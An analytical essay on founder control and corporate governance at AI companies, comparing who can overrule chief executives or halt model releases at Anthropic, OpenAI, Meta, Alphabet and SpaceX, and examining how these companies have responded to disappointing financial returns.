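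Kim and Michaely likewise found that as dual-class companies matured, they became less efficient than single-class ones, with lower profit margins, less innovation and lower labour productivity. Adams and Ferreira report that these companies' investment also became less responsive to good opportunities. When mature companies gave all their shares equal votes, their share prices rose by 4.4% on average, but young companies had no such gain. However, companies choose when to make this change, and may do so when investors are already optimistic about them.

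*The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) illustrates the danger of control that never expires with the example of Sumner Redstone, who built Viacom into a large media company. He still controlled it at 93, when a lawsuit alleged that he could no longer speak coherently. Outside investors owned about 90% of the company but could not intervene. Redstone is an extreme case, but controllers generally have an incentive to keep their special votes. A controller who gives them up loses all the private benefits of control and gains only in proportion to their stake if the company's value rises. With a 5% stake and private benefits of $1 billion, a controller would refuse unless equal votes added more than $20 billion to the company's value. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore propose that special votes expire after 10 or 15 years unless the other shareholders agree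 to extend them.

Alphabet listed in 2004 and Meta in 2012, so both are well past the age at which the average premium disappeared. SpaceX listed only in June 2026, but Elon Musk was already in his mid-fifties, older than the founders whose companies had the early premium. But these findings are averages over many industries, and a founder who moves an old company into a new technology may again know things that investors do not.

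Founder control does not always keep a chief executive in office longer. Adams and Ferreira estimate that the chief executives of newly listed dual-class companies spend 6.2 of the next ten years in the job, against 6.5 at single-class companies. But in one study they review, nearly 60% of chief executives at newly listed dual-class companies controlled less than a tenth of the votes, so the average is little guide to how long founders stay when they can outvote everyone else.

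### Overconfident founders

A founder might also persist with a bad project after sincerely misjudging it. The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate studied overconfidence through chief executives' stock options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Most executives have too much of their wealth in one company and should usually cash in valuable options fairly early, so the economists classified those who kept them unusually long as overconfident about the company's future.

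*CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005) found that overconfident chief executives' investment rose and fell more closely with the cash their companies had available. This makes sense if they overestimate their projects but are unwilling to issue shares at a price they consider too low. *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008) estimated that the odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher under an overconfident chief executive. The buyer's shares fell by 0.9% on average when an overconfident executive announced a deal, compared with 0.12% for others. Both papers treat holding on to stock options as a sign of overconfidence. An executive with good inside information might also hold on to them, but investors' poor opinion of the acquisitions gives some reason to doubt that this explains the whole pattern.

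Founders seem more prone to overconfidence. Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017) compared founders with other chief executives at large American companies in *Are Founder CEOs More Overconfident than Professional CEOs?* The founders used more optimistic language on Twitter and in calls with investors, and were more likely to publish earnings forecasts that proved too high. The way they held their stock options also suggested that they thought their companies were undervalued. Founding a company may require unusual optimism, since most people who judged the odds soberly might never try.

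Overconfidence needs a different remedy than private benefits. A founder who receives half the profits has a strong reason not to waste $10 billion knowingly, but will still spend it if convinced that the project will succeed. Increasing the founder's stake would not help and might encourage more investment. Someone else would need the power to refuse the spending, and secure founder control removes that power.

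### Caution about dangerous products

There is much less research on founders and safety. In *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (2015), Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak examined whether companies had more product recalls when more of their chief executive's pay was in stock options. Options reward a rise in the share price, but once the price is below what the holder would pay to buy the shares, further falls cost them nothing.

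Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and releasing a risky product has a 90% chance of raising them to $110 and a 10% chance of dropping them to $5. On average the shares would be worth $99.50, so someone who owns a million of them would expect to lose $500,000. An executive with a million options to buy at $100 that are about to expire would gain $10 million if the release went well and nothing otherwise, for an average gain of $9 million.

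The study found that companies whose chief executives had more stock options had more recalls, and that the relationship was weaker for founders and longer-serving executives. Founders may care more about the company's reputation, or own so many shares that options hardly affect their incentives. This is evidence that options influence founders less, but it doesn't show that founders make safer products. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, because a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale. And the study compared founders with other chief executives regardless of whether they had voting control.

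The wedge formula extends to safety decisions. In the earlier hypothetical release, the company expected to gain $2 billion at outsiders' expense. A controlling founder who held the model back would give up α times that gain, which is $1 billion with half the profits, $260 million with 13% and $40 million with 2%. A founder with a smaller stake can therefore care less about safety and still find it worthwhile to hold the model back.

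A founder with a small stake also bears little of the financial loss from a reckless decision. If a release were likely to cost the company $2 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, a founder with 2% of the profits would expect to lose only $40 million, and might accept that to be first with an important model. Private benefits could therefore favour either releasing a model or holding it back, depending on whether the founder cares more about winning or about avoiding harm. Overconfidence makes release more likely if founders who overestimate their products also underestimate the risks.

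Ordinary shareholders would probably oppose a release that was bad for the company, but they would also have a financial reason to oppose a delay or withdrawal that mainly protected other people, as Boeing's shareholders probably did after the first 737 MAX crash. Founder control weakens market pressure against both waste and costly caution. A founder-controlled company should therefore be slower to cut a failing programme when its shares fall, but it should also find it easier to hold back a profitable model after a safety warning, if the founder wants to.

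## Who can overrule the chief executive at each AI company?

A chief executive can keep funding a failing programme, or release a risky model, unless someone else has the authority to block the decision. At Meta, nobody inside the company has lasting authority over Mark Zuckerberg, who is both chief executive and controlling shareholder. Alphabet's founders have enough votes to overrule its chief executive, who is not a founder. Anthropic's founders have a majority of the general shareholder vote but elect only three of the seven directors. At OpenAI, a charity appoints the directors.

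The board can dismiss the chief executive, so whoever chooses the board holds most of the power over that person. The table sets out the legal position and reflects Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 and OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025.

| Company | Who elects the directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can stop a release | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
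| Anthropic | A trust elects four of seven, and the founders' share decides the other three | A majority of the board, which the trust's four directors can form | The board | The board and the founders together; founders and employees can overrule the trust |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a charity | The board, which the Foundation can replace | The board, or the Foundation's safety committee | The board, after notice to two attorneys general |
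| Meta | Zuckerberg | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Zuckerberg or the board | Zuckerberg, with a board he elects |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | The board, which the two founders can replace | The chief executive or the board | The two founders, with a board they elect |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Elon Musk, through high-vote shares | The board, which Musk can replace | Musk or the board | Musk, with a board he elects |
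| Microsoft and Amazon | All shareholders, with one vote per share | The board | The chief executive or the board | The board and a majority of shareholders |

### Anthropic's five classes of share

The public can buy only Anthropic's Class A shares, which carry one vote each and a claim on profits. The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds the single Class F share. That share has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary document for the listing.

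The Class F share gives the founders more lasting control than ordinary high-vote shares would. In the earlier dual-class example, the founder's 53% of the votes would shrink every time the company issued new one-vote shares. Anthropic's founders would still have 50.1% of the votes even if the company doubled the number of its Class A shares.

Unless most of the founders agree on how to vote, their Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If 70% of the Class A votes favoured a proposal, 70% of the Class F votes would too, so the ordinary shareholders would in effect decide the matter.

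The Class F share ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then, the remaining founders keep the full 50.1%, even as others leave. If four founders left, any two of the other three could decide a general vote.

Once the share is gone, the directors will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Only about a third of the board will then come up for election each year, which makes a quick takeover harder. The founders' departure would therefore give ordinary shareholders more influence, but only gradually.

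The founders' financial stake is far smaller than their share of the votes. Lichtenberg reports that each owned about 240 million Class A shares when Anthropic filed for its listing. He also equates 846.8 million shares with about 5% of the company, which implies that there are roughly 17 billion shares in total and that the seven founders together own about 10%. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% together.

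A founder can give away up to 98% of their stake and still have a say in the Class F vote. If all seven did so, they would own about 0.2% of the company, and by the wedge formula a controller with that stake would accept a $50 billion loss to the company for $100 million in private benefits. But the formula assumes the controller makes the decision, and Anthropic's founders do not choose most of the directors who would have to approve such an investment.

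Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, may still control the votes of some shares that founders or others give away. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's filings include two irrevocable proxies that let him vote shares held by two charities. Those votes add little while the founders are united, because the founders already have a majority. They would be more useful to him if the founders were deadlocked or the Class F share had ended, since the Class A shareholders would then decide.

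Class N shares have the same claim on profits as Class A but no general vote. Anthropic's business partners hold most of them. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) cites the final prospectus as showing that Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the listing and Google 13.4%, excluding some extra shares that the banks could sell. If Amazon sold its stake to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares would generally become Class A and gain votes, but the buyer would still share the remaining 49.9% of the vote with everyone else.

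Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which have no economic rights and vote only on certain matters. Those matters include a way to overrule the trust.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works, and how it could end

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the remaining kind of share, Class T, which lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors but entitles it to none of the profits. Its trustees are mission guardians, meaning people with the power to put a company's mission ahead of its investors' returns. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to keep the trustees from having any financial interest in the company.

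The trust has five trustee seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic issued the prospectus. Lichtenberg lists the four trustees in office in October as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Shareholders don't elect the trustees, who choose new trustees themselves by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

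The trustees must notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee before appointing a new trustee. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, is joining that committee. Stock-exchange rules normally require the committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board. Notice is weaker than a veto, but it gives the founders a chance to object before a new trustee takes office.

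*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees cannot order a delay to a model themselves, but they can appoint directors who would and replace directors who refuse. In October, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both of whom the trust had elected.

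The trust's four seats out of seven give it a majority only when all four are filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, describes the board shortly before the listing. The trust had elected only three of the six directors then serving, because Jay Kreps had resigned in May and nobody had replaced him. The other three were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom preferred shareholders had elected.

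Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so Amodei could have decided an evenly split board vote on a release. A tied vote to dismiss him would have failed even without his tie-breaking vote, so the trust's directors would have needed to win over his sister or Razavi. The trust had the legal right to a majority but went several months without using it.

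Zinner notes that one of the trust's four appointments to a full board needs an additional approval. Without that approval, the trust might again have three directors, the same number that shareholders elect.

Suppose all four of the trust's seats are full, and its directors want to hold back a model that Amodei wants to release. The four can outvote the other three directors and dismiss Amodei if he refuses to comply. The founders cannot remove the four, because Class F shares carry no vote on those seats. The founders could refuse to re-elect the other three directors, but that would not change the majority, so they would have to change the trust to get their way.

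Anthropic's trust had a kill switch from the start, meaning a rule that lets a large majority of shareholders remove the trustees who guard the company's mission. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described three ways to amend the arrangements. The trustees could agree a change with the shareholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of shareholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent. This third route was meant as a failsafe against the trustees, and the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful.

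Under an older version of Anthropic's charter, changing the provisions on the trust required approval from three-quarters of the board. One route also required 85% of the general voting power, excluding non-voting shares and the trust's own, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post by the monitoring project AI Lab Watch.

By October 2026 the charter had changed. According to loops, it contained no way for other shareholders to override the trust. loops inferred that any such rule must be in the trust's own agreement, which was still private. Anthropic published the trust and founder agreements with its listing documents a few weeks later.

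Those documents gave the power to different people. Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This fits with Business Standard's earlier report, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), that Anthropic planned to give employees a special class of stock for tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

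In 2023 the kill switch protected shareholders. Since the listing, outside shareholders have been unable to win any general vote that the founders oppose, even if they all vote together. If Anthropic had kept an 85% threshold and counted the Class F share towards it, the founders would also have needed about 70% of the Class A votes, but outsiders could never have reached the threshold without the founders. A kill switch that depends on founders and staff does little to protect investors from an overcautious trust unless the founders agree with the investors.

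The employees might therefore make the final decision in the dispute over the model. Many of them know more about the model than the trustees do. They also tend to own shares or options, so a long delay could cost them money even though their Class E shares pay nothing.

Under Delaware law, other changes to the company's charter generally require the approval of both the board and the shareholders. The trust's directors and the founders could therefore each block an amendment that the other wanted. The trust's right to elect directors has no expiry date. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions if the Class T share passed to someone outside the trust.

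### OpenAI's charity and its safety committee

OpenAI began as a charity that controlled a profit-making company. In October 2025 it turned the company into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation controls the Group regardless of the size of its stake, because it has special rights to appoint the Group's directors and can remove them at any time.

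State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed to satisfy those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. It accepted several conditions in return for their agreement not to oppose the reorganisation. One requires the Group's directors to consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation must usually balance its mission against shareholders' financial interests.

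The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require OpenAI to reduce a risk before releasing a model. The committee can halt the release even if the model meets the company's own safety standards. None of the other companies here has given a body outside the operating company's board such direct power to stop a product. Anthropic's trust would have to act through the directors it elects.

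The committee has no comparable power over ordinary investments. If OpenAI kept paying for a failing data-centre programme, its board would have to intervene, or the Foundation would have to replace the board.

Replacing the Group's board would be awkward for the Foundation because the two boards overlap. At the time of the reorganisation, all but one of the Foundation's directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the Group's board. To remove the Group's directors, the Foundation would have had to persuade most of its own directors to vote for their own removal from the Group's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who chaired the safety committee and attended the Group's board meetings only as an observer.

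OpenAI promised that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the safety committee's chair, would not sit on the Group's board. Two directors can raise concerns but cannot outvote the others. Boards normally choose their committees' members, so the safety committee's independence depends partly on directors who are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

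The attorneys general are an outside check on OpenAI, which agreed to notify them before making significant changes to its governance. OpenAI does not need their approval for every change, but the notice gives them time to object or go to court. Anthropic's trust has no equivalent supervisor, because Anthropic has never been a charity.

### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, and a claim on about 13% of its profits. Meta's directors could legally dismiss him or refuse to approve a data centre, but they know he could then replace them at the next election. The board therefore probably couldn't overrule him for long unless he accepted its decision.

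Raising money from new investors would weaken Zuckerberg's control of Meta only slowly. If Meta had 100 shares, and he owned 13 with ten votes each while everyone else owned 87 with one vote each, he would have 130 of the 217 votes, or 60%. Meta would have to issue another 43 one-vote shares before he lost his majority. KSL carried a headline in October that Meta was considering raising $95 billion by selling shares. Even if investors valued the company at only $1 trillion, that would be less than a tenth of its value, so Zuckerberg would comfortably keep control.

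Page and Brin together hold a little over half of Alphabet's votes and a claim to roughly a tenth of its profits. Neither has a majority alone, so they control the company only when they vote together. If they voted on opposite sides, the other shareholders would decide the result. Anthropic's founders have a rule for such disagreements.

Founder control works quite differently at Alphabet than at Meta because Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not a founder. If he persisted with a failing AI programme, the founders could have him removed, probably more easily than thousands of scattered shareholders could. But if the founders were committed to the programme and Pichai tried to cut it, he would have little protection.

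SpaceX also has dual-class shares. Before the company merged with xAI and listed its shares, regulatory filings put Musk's stake at about 42% and his share of the votes at about 79%. Both transactions brought in new shareholders, so his stake is probably smaller now. Musk bears a far larger share of any loss at his company than Zuckerberg does at Meta, which gives him a stronger financial reason to avoid waste. However, his other businesses may give him private reasons to keep spending.

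Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, and the company dropped that status the following year. A controlling founder can remove a legal commitment to the public unless someone else has to agree. At Anthropic, the trust's directors would have to agree, and at OpenAI, the attorneys general would at least receive notice.

The next table compares each controller's power with its share of the profits. The figures for Musk predate the merger and the listing.

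| Controller | Voting or appointment power | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | About 60% of votes | About 13% |
| Larry Page and Sergey Brin (Alphabet) | Just over 50% of votes | Roughly 10% |
| Elon Musk (SpaceX) | About 79% of votes | About 42% |
| Anthropic's seven founders | 50.1% of general votes; three of seven directors | About 10%, or 2% after their pledges |
| Anthropic's trust | Four of seven directors | None |
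| OpenAI Foundation | All of the directors | About 26% |

The gap between control and financial stake can be wider for mission guardians than for any founder. Anthropic's trust loses no money if the company gives up $10 billion by delaying a model, and the arrangement is meant to work that way. For the same reason, the trust has no financial incentive to stop the company from wasting $10 billion on unnecessary computing capacity. To intervene, trustees would have to see the waste as a threat to the mission, perhaps because a weaker company could do less for safety.

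### Microsoft and Amazon

No shareholder controls Microsoft or Amazon. Each share carries one vote, and the largest shareholders at both include fund managers that invest for millions of savers. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, has less than a tenth of the votes. His role as executive chair gives him much more influence than his votes do, but the other shareholders could outvote him.

The directors of these companies can dismiss the chief executive without worrying that a founder will reverse the decision. It is less certain that shareholders can make them do so. Most board elections have only as many candidates as seats. An investor trying to force a change at a company worth $3 trillion would need $30 billion to buy just 1% of it, and would then have to persuade the large fund managers to support the change.

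Unlike at Meta, where shareholders could never succeed without Zuckerberg's support, widespread ownership allows dissatisfaction to build until enough shareholders act together to stop a failing investment, though it doesn't guarantee that they will. The same shareholders could also punish a chief executive for holding back a profitable model, and neither company has a trust or charity that could protect that decision.

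### What staff, suppliers and lenders can do

The legal power to dismiss a chief executive is of little use if exercising it would wreck the company. OpenAI's directors used this power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Skilled employees can usually find work at a competitor, and a company that loses many of them may be unable to continue its research.

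Anthropic has given its employees some of this influence through voting shares, called Class E. Rijo reports that employees lose these shares if they go to work for a rival. This makes leaving slightly less attractive and prevents competitors' employees from voting on Anthropic's affairs. But the shares have no economic value, and staff who strongly opposed a decision could still threaten to resign.

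Suppliers can have great influence without any votes. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC all bought Class N shares in a private sale alongside Anthropic's listing. Zinner notes that five of the seven sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. Google and Microsoft also develop their own AI models, so a delay at Anthropic could harm them as shareholders but help them as competitors.

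The conditions in these suppliers' contracts matter more than the shares. Broadcom agreed in March 2026 to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes (promises to pay later) instead of cash rent for chips. Rijo reports that the notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter instead of paying. The rate is 13% on notes that Anthropic issues during a breach period, as defined in the agreement.

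On $10 billion of notes, the higher rate would add about $430 million to the debt in the first year. Anthropic could afford that, but several such penalties at once might discourage a board from making a decision that risked breaching the company's contracts.

Google's funding is more directly relevant to a safety pause. Its agreement with Anthropic allowed it to make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. If Anthropic held back an important model, it might miss a target and lose access to some of the money just as its sales were falling. This would happen automatically under the contract, without any threat from Google. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how much revenue it could lose before missing one.

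The listing reduced this pressure considerably. Google's purchase of about $10 billion of shares counted towards its commitment, leaving only another $10 billion of conditional funding. AMD had agreed to invest up to $5 billion as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and it paid half of that at the listing. Anthropic estimated that it would keep about $117 billion from the public and private share sales. According to Zinner, about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fell due in the 12 months after September 2026, so the new money alone would cover those payments.

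In the longer term, Anthropic is more exposed. Its commitments total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and infrastructure, and it will have to pay most of that from future sales or further fundraising. The trust's directors could order a pause, but they could not end the payments, as with the take-or-pay contracts discussed earlier. Zinner cautions that having these contractual rights does not mean a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

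OpenAI has similar obligations. As part of its reorganisation, it agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which is also one of its largest shareholders. OpenAI's directors could hardly ignore a supplier of that size, even though Microsoft does not appoint them.

Meta and Alphabet can pay for more of their spending from advertising revenue, so outside lenders have had less say over it. That may be changing because most of the biggest spenders now report negative free cash flow. Even founders who can outvote all other shareholders may have to persuade lenders to finance their plans.

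## How have AI companies responded to disappointing returns?

Meta has the longest public record of a founder funding a project through years of bad results. In October 2021 Mark Zuckerberg renamed the company, then Facebook, after the metaverse, a network of virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets. Meta's Reality Labs unit makes the headsets, software and smart glasses, and Meta publishes the unit's results separately.

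### Meta and the metaverse

| Year | Reality Labs revenue, $ billion | Operating loss, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2020 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| 2022 | 2.2 | 13.7 |
| 2023 | 1.9 | 16.1 |
| 2024 | 2.1 | 17.7 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 19.2 |
| 2026 (forecast) | | 18 to 19 |
| 2027 (forecast) | | about 15 |

The forecasts are Meta's own, from October 2026, as reported by 杨 (2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*.

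In 2022 Meta's annual revenue fell for the first time, and its shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value. In October Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, published a letter asking Meta to cut staff costs by 20% and capital expenditure by at least $5 billion a year, and to spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse. Two days later Meta told investors to expect significantly larger losses at Reality Labs in 2023. The shares fell by about a quarter the next day.

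Meta then did much of what Gerstner wanted, except on the metaverse. It announced 11,000 job cuts in November and another 10,000 in March 2023, together about a quarter of its staff. Capital expenditure fell from $32 billion in 2022 to $28 billion in 2023. But Reality Labs lost $2.4 billion more in 2023 than in 2022, and its losses from 2023 to 2025 came to about $53 billion, compared with the $15 billion that three years at Gerstner's limit would have cost.

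The case fairly easily meets the first two conditions for escalation. The unit's annual loss nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025 while its revenue stayed flat, which is clear negative feedback. Zuckerberg had the authority to stop, and stopping would have saved a lot of money because much of the spending went to salaries and research.

The third condition is harder to judge. Zuckerberg had said from the start that the metaverse would take about a decade to pay off, so a few bad years were not a failure by his own standard. Meta's smart glasses, which draw on some of the same research, have also sold well. But Gerstner, who called for a much smaller programme, had no earlier decision to defend, although he owned shares and may have wanted a quick recovery. When Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta was considering cutting its metaverse budget by up to 30%, the shares rose by more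 than 3% that day. Investors evidently thought the company was worth more with a smaller programme. The headsets and virtual worlds therefore probably meet all three conditions from about 2022, while the glasses probably do not.

Sunk costs may not explain why Meta kept funding Reality Labs. Zuckerberg has a claim on about 13% of Meta's profits, so he bore nearly $12 billion of the $88 billion that the unit lost before tax from 2019 to 2025. If all of that money was wasted, the wedge formula implies that running the project would have had to be worth more to him personally than his share of the loss. It seems more likely that he was sincerely over-optimistic about the project.

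Meta did eventually scale back Reality Labs, with Zuckerberg still in charge. In January 2026 it cut about a tenth of the unit's jobs and closed several game studios. By October it was moving money from the unit to AI, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). This counts against a strong version of the prediction that leaders cannot abandon their own projects. But the retreat began more than three years after the investor revolt, and Meta still expects a larger loss in 2027 than the one that provoked the revolt. Zuckerberg may also have found it easier to give up one ambitious project because he had another to fund.

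### The turn to AI

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of AI models that anyone could download. Many developers found them weaker than Meta's published test scores had suggested, and Meta postponed the largest one. Zuckerberg responded by spending more. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI division. Meta's capital expenditure for 2025 was $72 billion, above the $60 billion to $65 billion it had forecast.

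This probably doesn't meet the first condition for escalation, although it looks like escalation. A weak model is clear evidence about the team that built it, but much weaker evidence about whether Meta needs data centres, which also run the systems that choose advertisements. Meta changed the research leadership, in line with the work on successors, but the person who set the overall strategy stayed.

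Results since then have been mixed. Meta's revenue grew 26% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and Gerut reports that the shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading. Capital expenditure for the quarter rose 80%, from $19.4 billion to $34.9 billion, and free cash flow was negative $2.1 billion. *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* (Almazora, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada opened accounts with the AI agent Muse within about six weeks of its launch. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects the AI businesses to start adding revenue in 2027. That forecast and the tenfold efficiency target for Muse will make any failure easier to recognise.

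Zuckerberg explained his heavy spending in a podcast interview in September 2025. He accepted that AI might be a bubble and "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate. But he thought the greater risk was building on the assumption that superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans) would arrive in five years, and then seeing it arrive in three (quoted in Lazarus, 2025, *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*).

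His comparison is forward-looking, so it is not the sunk-cost fallacy. If p is the chance that the technology arrives early, D is what Meta would lose by being late and M is the amount it would waste by building too soon, building fast is better if

p × D > (1 − p) × M

If M is $200 billion and the chance of early arrival is one in two, building is justified only if being late would cost Meta more than $200 billion. That threshold rises to $600 billion if the chance is one in four, and to $1.8 trillion if it is one in ten. The decision therefore depends on the chance of early arrival and the cost of being late, neither of which anyone can observe, and a founder who overestimates both will sincerely conclude that he should build.

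The comparison also leaves out the option of building in stages. Meta could first secure land and electricity, which take years to obtain, and order the chips later. Zuckerberg also did not say what evidence would make him slow down. Without such a standard, the same argument can support spending another $200 billion after the first $200 billion has brought disappointing returns.

### OpenAI's flat autumn

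OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue (recent sales extended over a full year) of about $50 billion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The figure had barely changed in two months and was about 20% lower than the company had expected. The *Journal* partly attributed this to the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model.

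The change was abrupt, since sales had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts the third-quarter operating loss at $13.5 billion. Other reports give an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion, which leaves out some costs, on revenue of about $10 billion. Even by the lower figure, OpenAI spent more than twice its revenue.

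Annualised revenue is easy to misread because companies can calculate it in different ways. In October, AI shares fell on news that OpenAI's figure was much lower than investors had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). The widely quoted figure of $70 billion had counted sales through partners in full, so the $20 billion difference did not mean that OpenAI's business had shrunk. Two months of flat annualised revenue is better evidence of a problem, provided that the company calculated the figure in the same way both times.

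OpenAI had reduced some of its plans earlier in the year. In February 2026 it told investors to expect about $600 billion in computing spending by 2030, whereas Altman had previously spoken of about $1.4 trillion in commitments over eight years. The two figures cover different periods, so the reduction was smaller than it appears. In March OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video-making app, which used a lot of computing power. Both decisions show that the company can drop expensive plans, but they came before the autumn slowdown, so they aren't evidence of how it responds to one.

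Under the three-part test, a missed internal target is good evidence of negative feedback because the company set the target itself. But two flat months are a short record, and OpenAI says that its annualised revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter. Long contracts, including its $250 billion cloud deal with Microsoft, limit its option to stop. The test also calls for an unbiased forecast. New investors have been reluctant to buy OpenAI's shares even at a reduced price, which suggests that they expect less from the company than they used to, but not necessarily that additional spending will lose money.

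It is therefore too early to describe OpenAI's persistence as escalation of commitment. Contracts it signs from now on will be better evidence either way than those it is already honouring.

### Anthropic's slower growth

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The quarter could still be considered disappointing because quarter-over-quarter revenue growth fell from about 144% to 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

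Revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion in the third, so the slowdown is not just the usual fall in percentage growth as a company gets bigger. Price cuts and discounts account for about $600 million of the change. Mowshowitz attributed much of the rest to unpopular models and stronger competition from OpenAI, and expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

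Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic as blaming the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without the charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. With the charges, it would still have broken even if the short-notice capacity had been about 11% cheaper, and Anthropic said that comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts costs significantly less.

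Anthropic lost money because it had reserved too little capacity for its customers, which is the main reason to see the loss as a sign of growth. Signing longer contracts is a sensible response to that shortage. Excluding share-based pay and the donation charges, its profit rose slightly, although its margin fell from 19% to 15%. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing and still had $131 billion of it. Its operations and investments together brought in more cash than they used in the first half of the year.

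Investors seem to agree. Landymore reports that the November stock-market listing raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. By 4 December the shares were 45% above the listing price, according to Forlini. These buyers knew about the slower growth and the operating loss, and most had no earlier decision to justify. Their judgement is a useful substitute for an unbiased forecast, but they could be biased by the same enthusiasm as the company.

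The case for concern is that Anthropic has committed to spending far more than its customers have committed to paying it. Its spending commitments total $895.4 billion over up to two decades. Another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments falls outside that total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company owes much of the money however much capacity it uses. Many of its customers, by contrast, can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue.

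Anthropic needs to keep growing. The $70.7 billion that falls due in the 12 months after September is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and it does not include staff pay. The proceeds of the listing would not cover many years of such payments.

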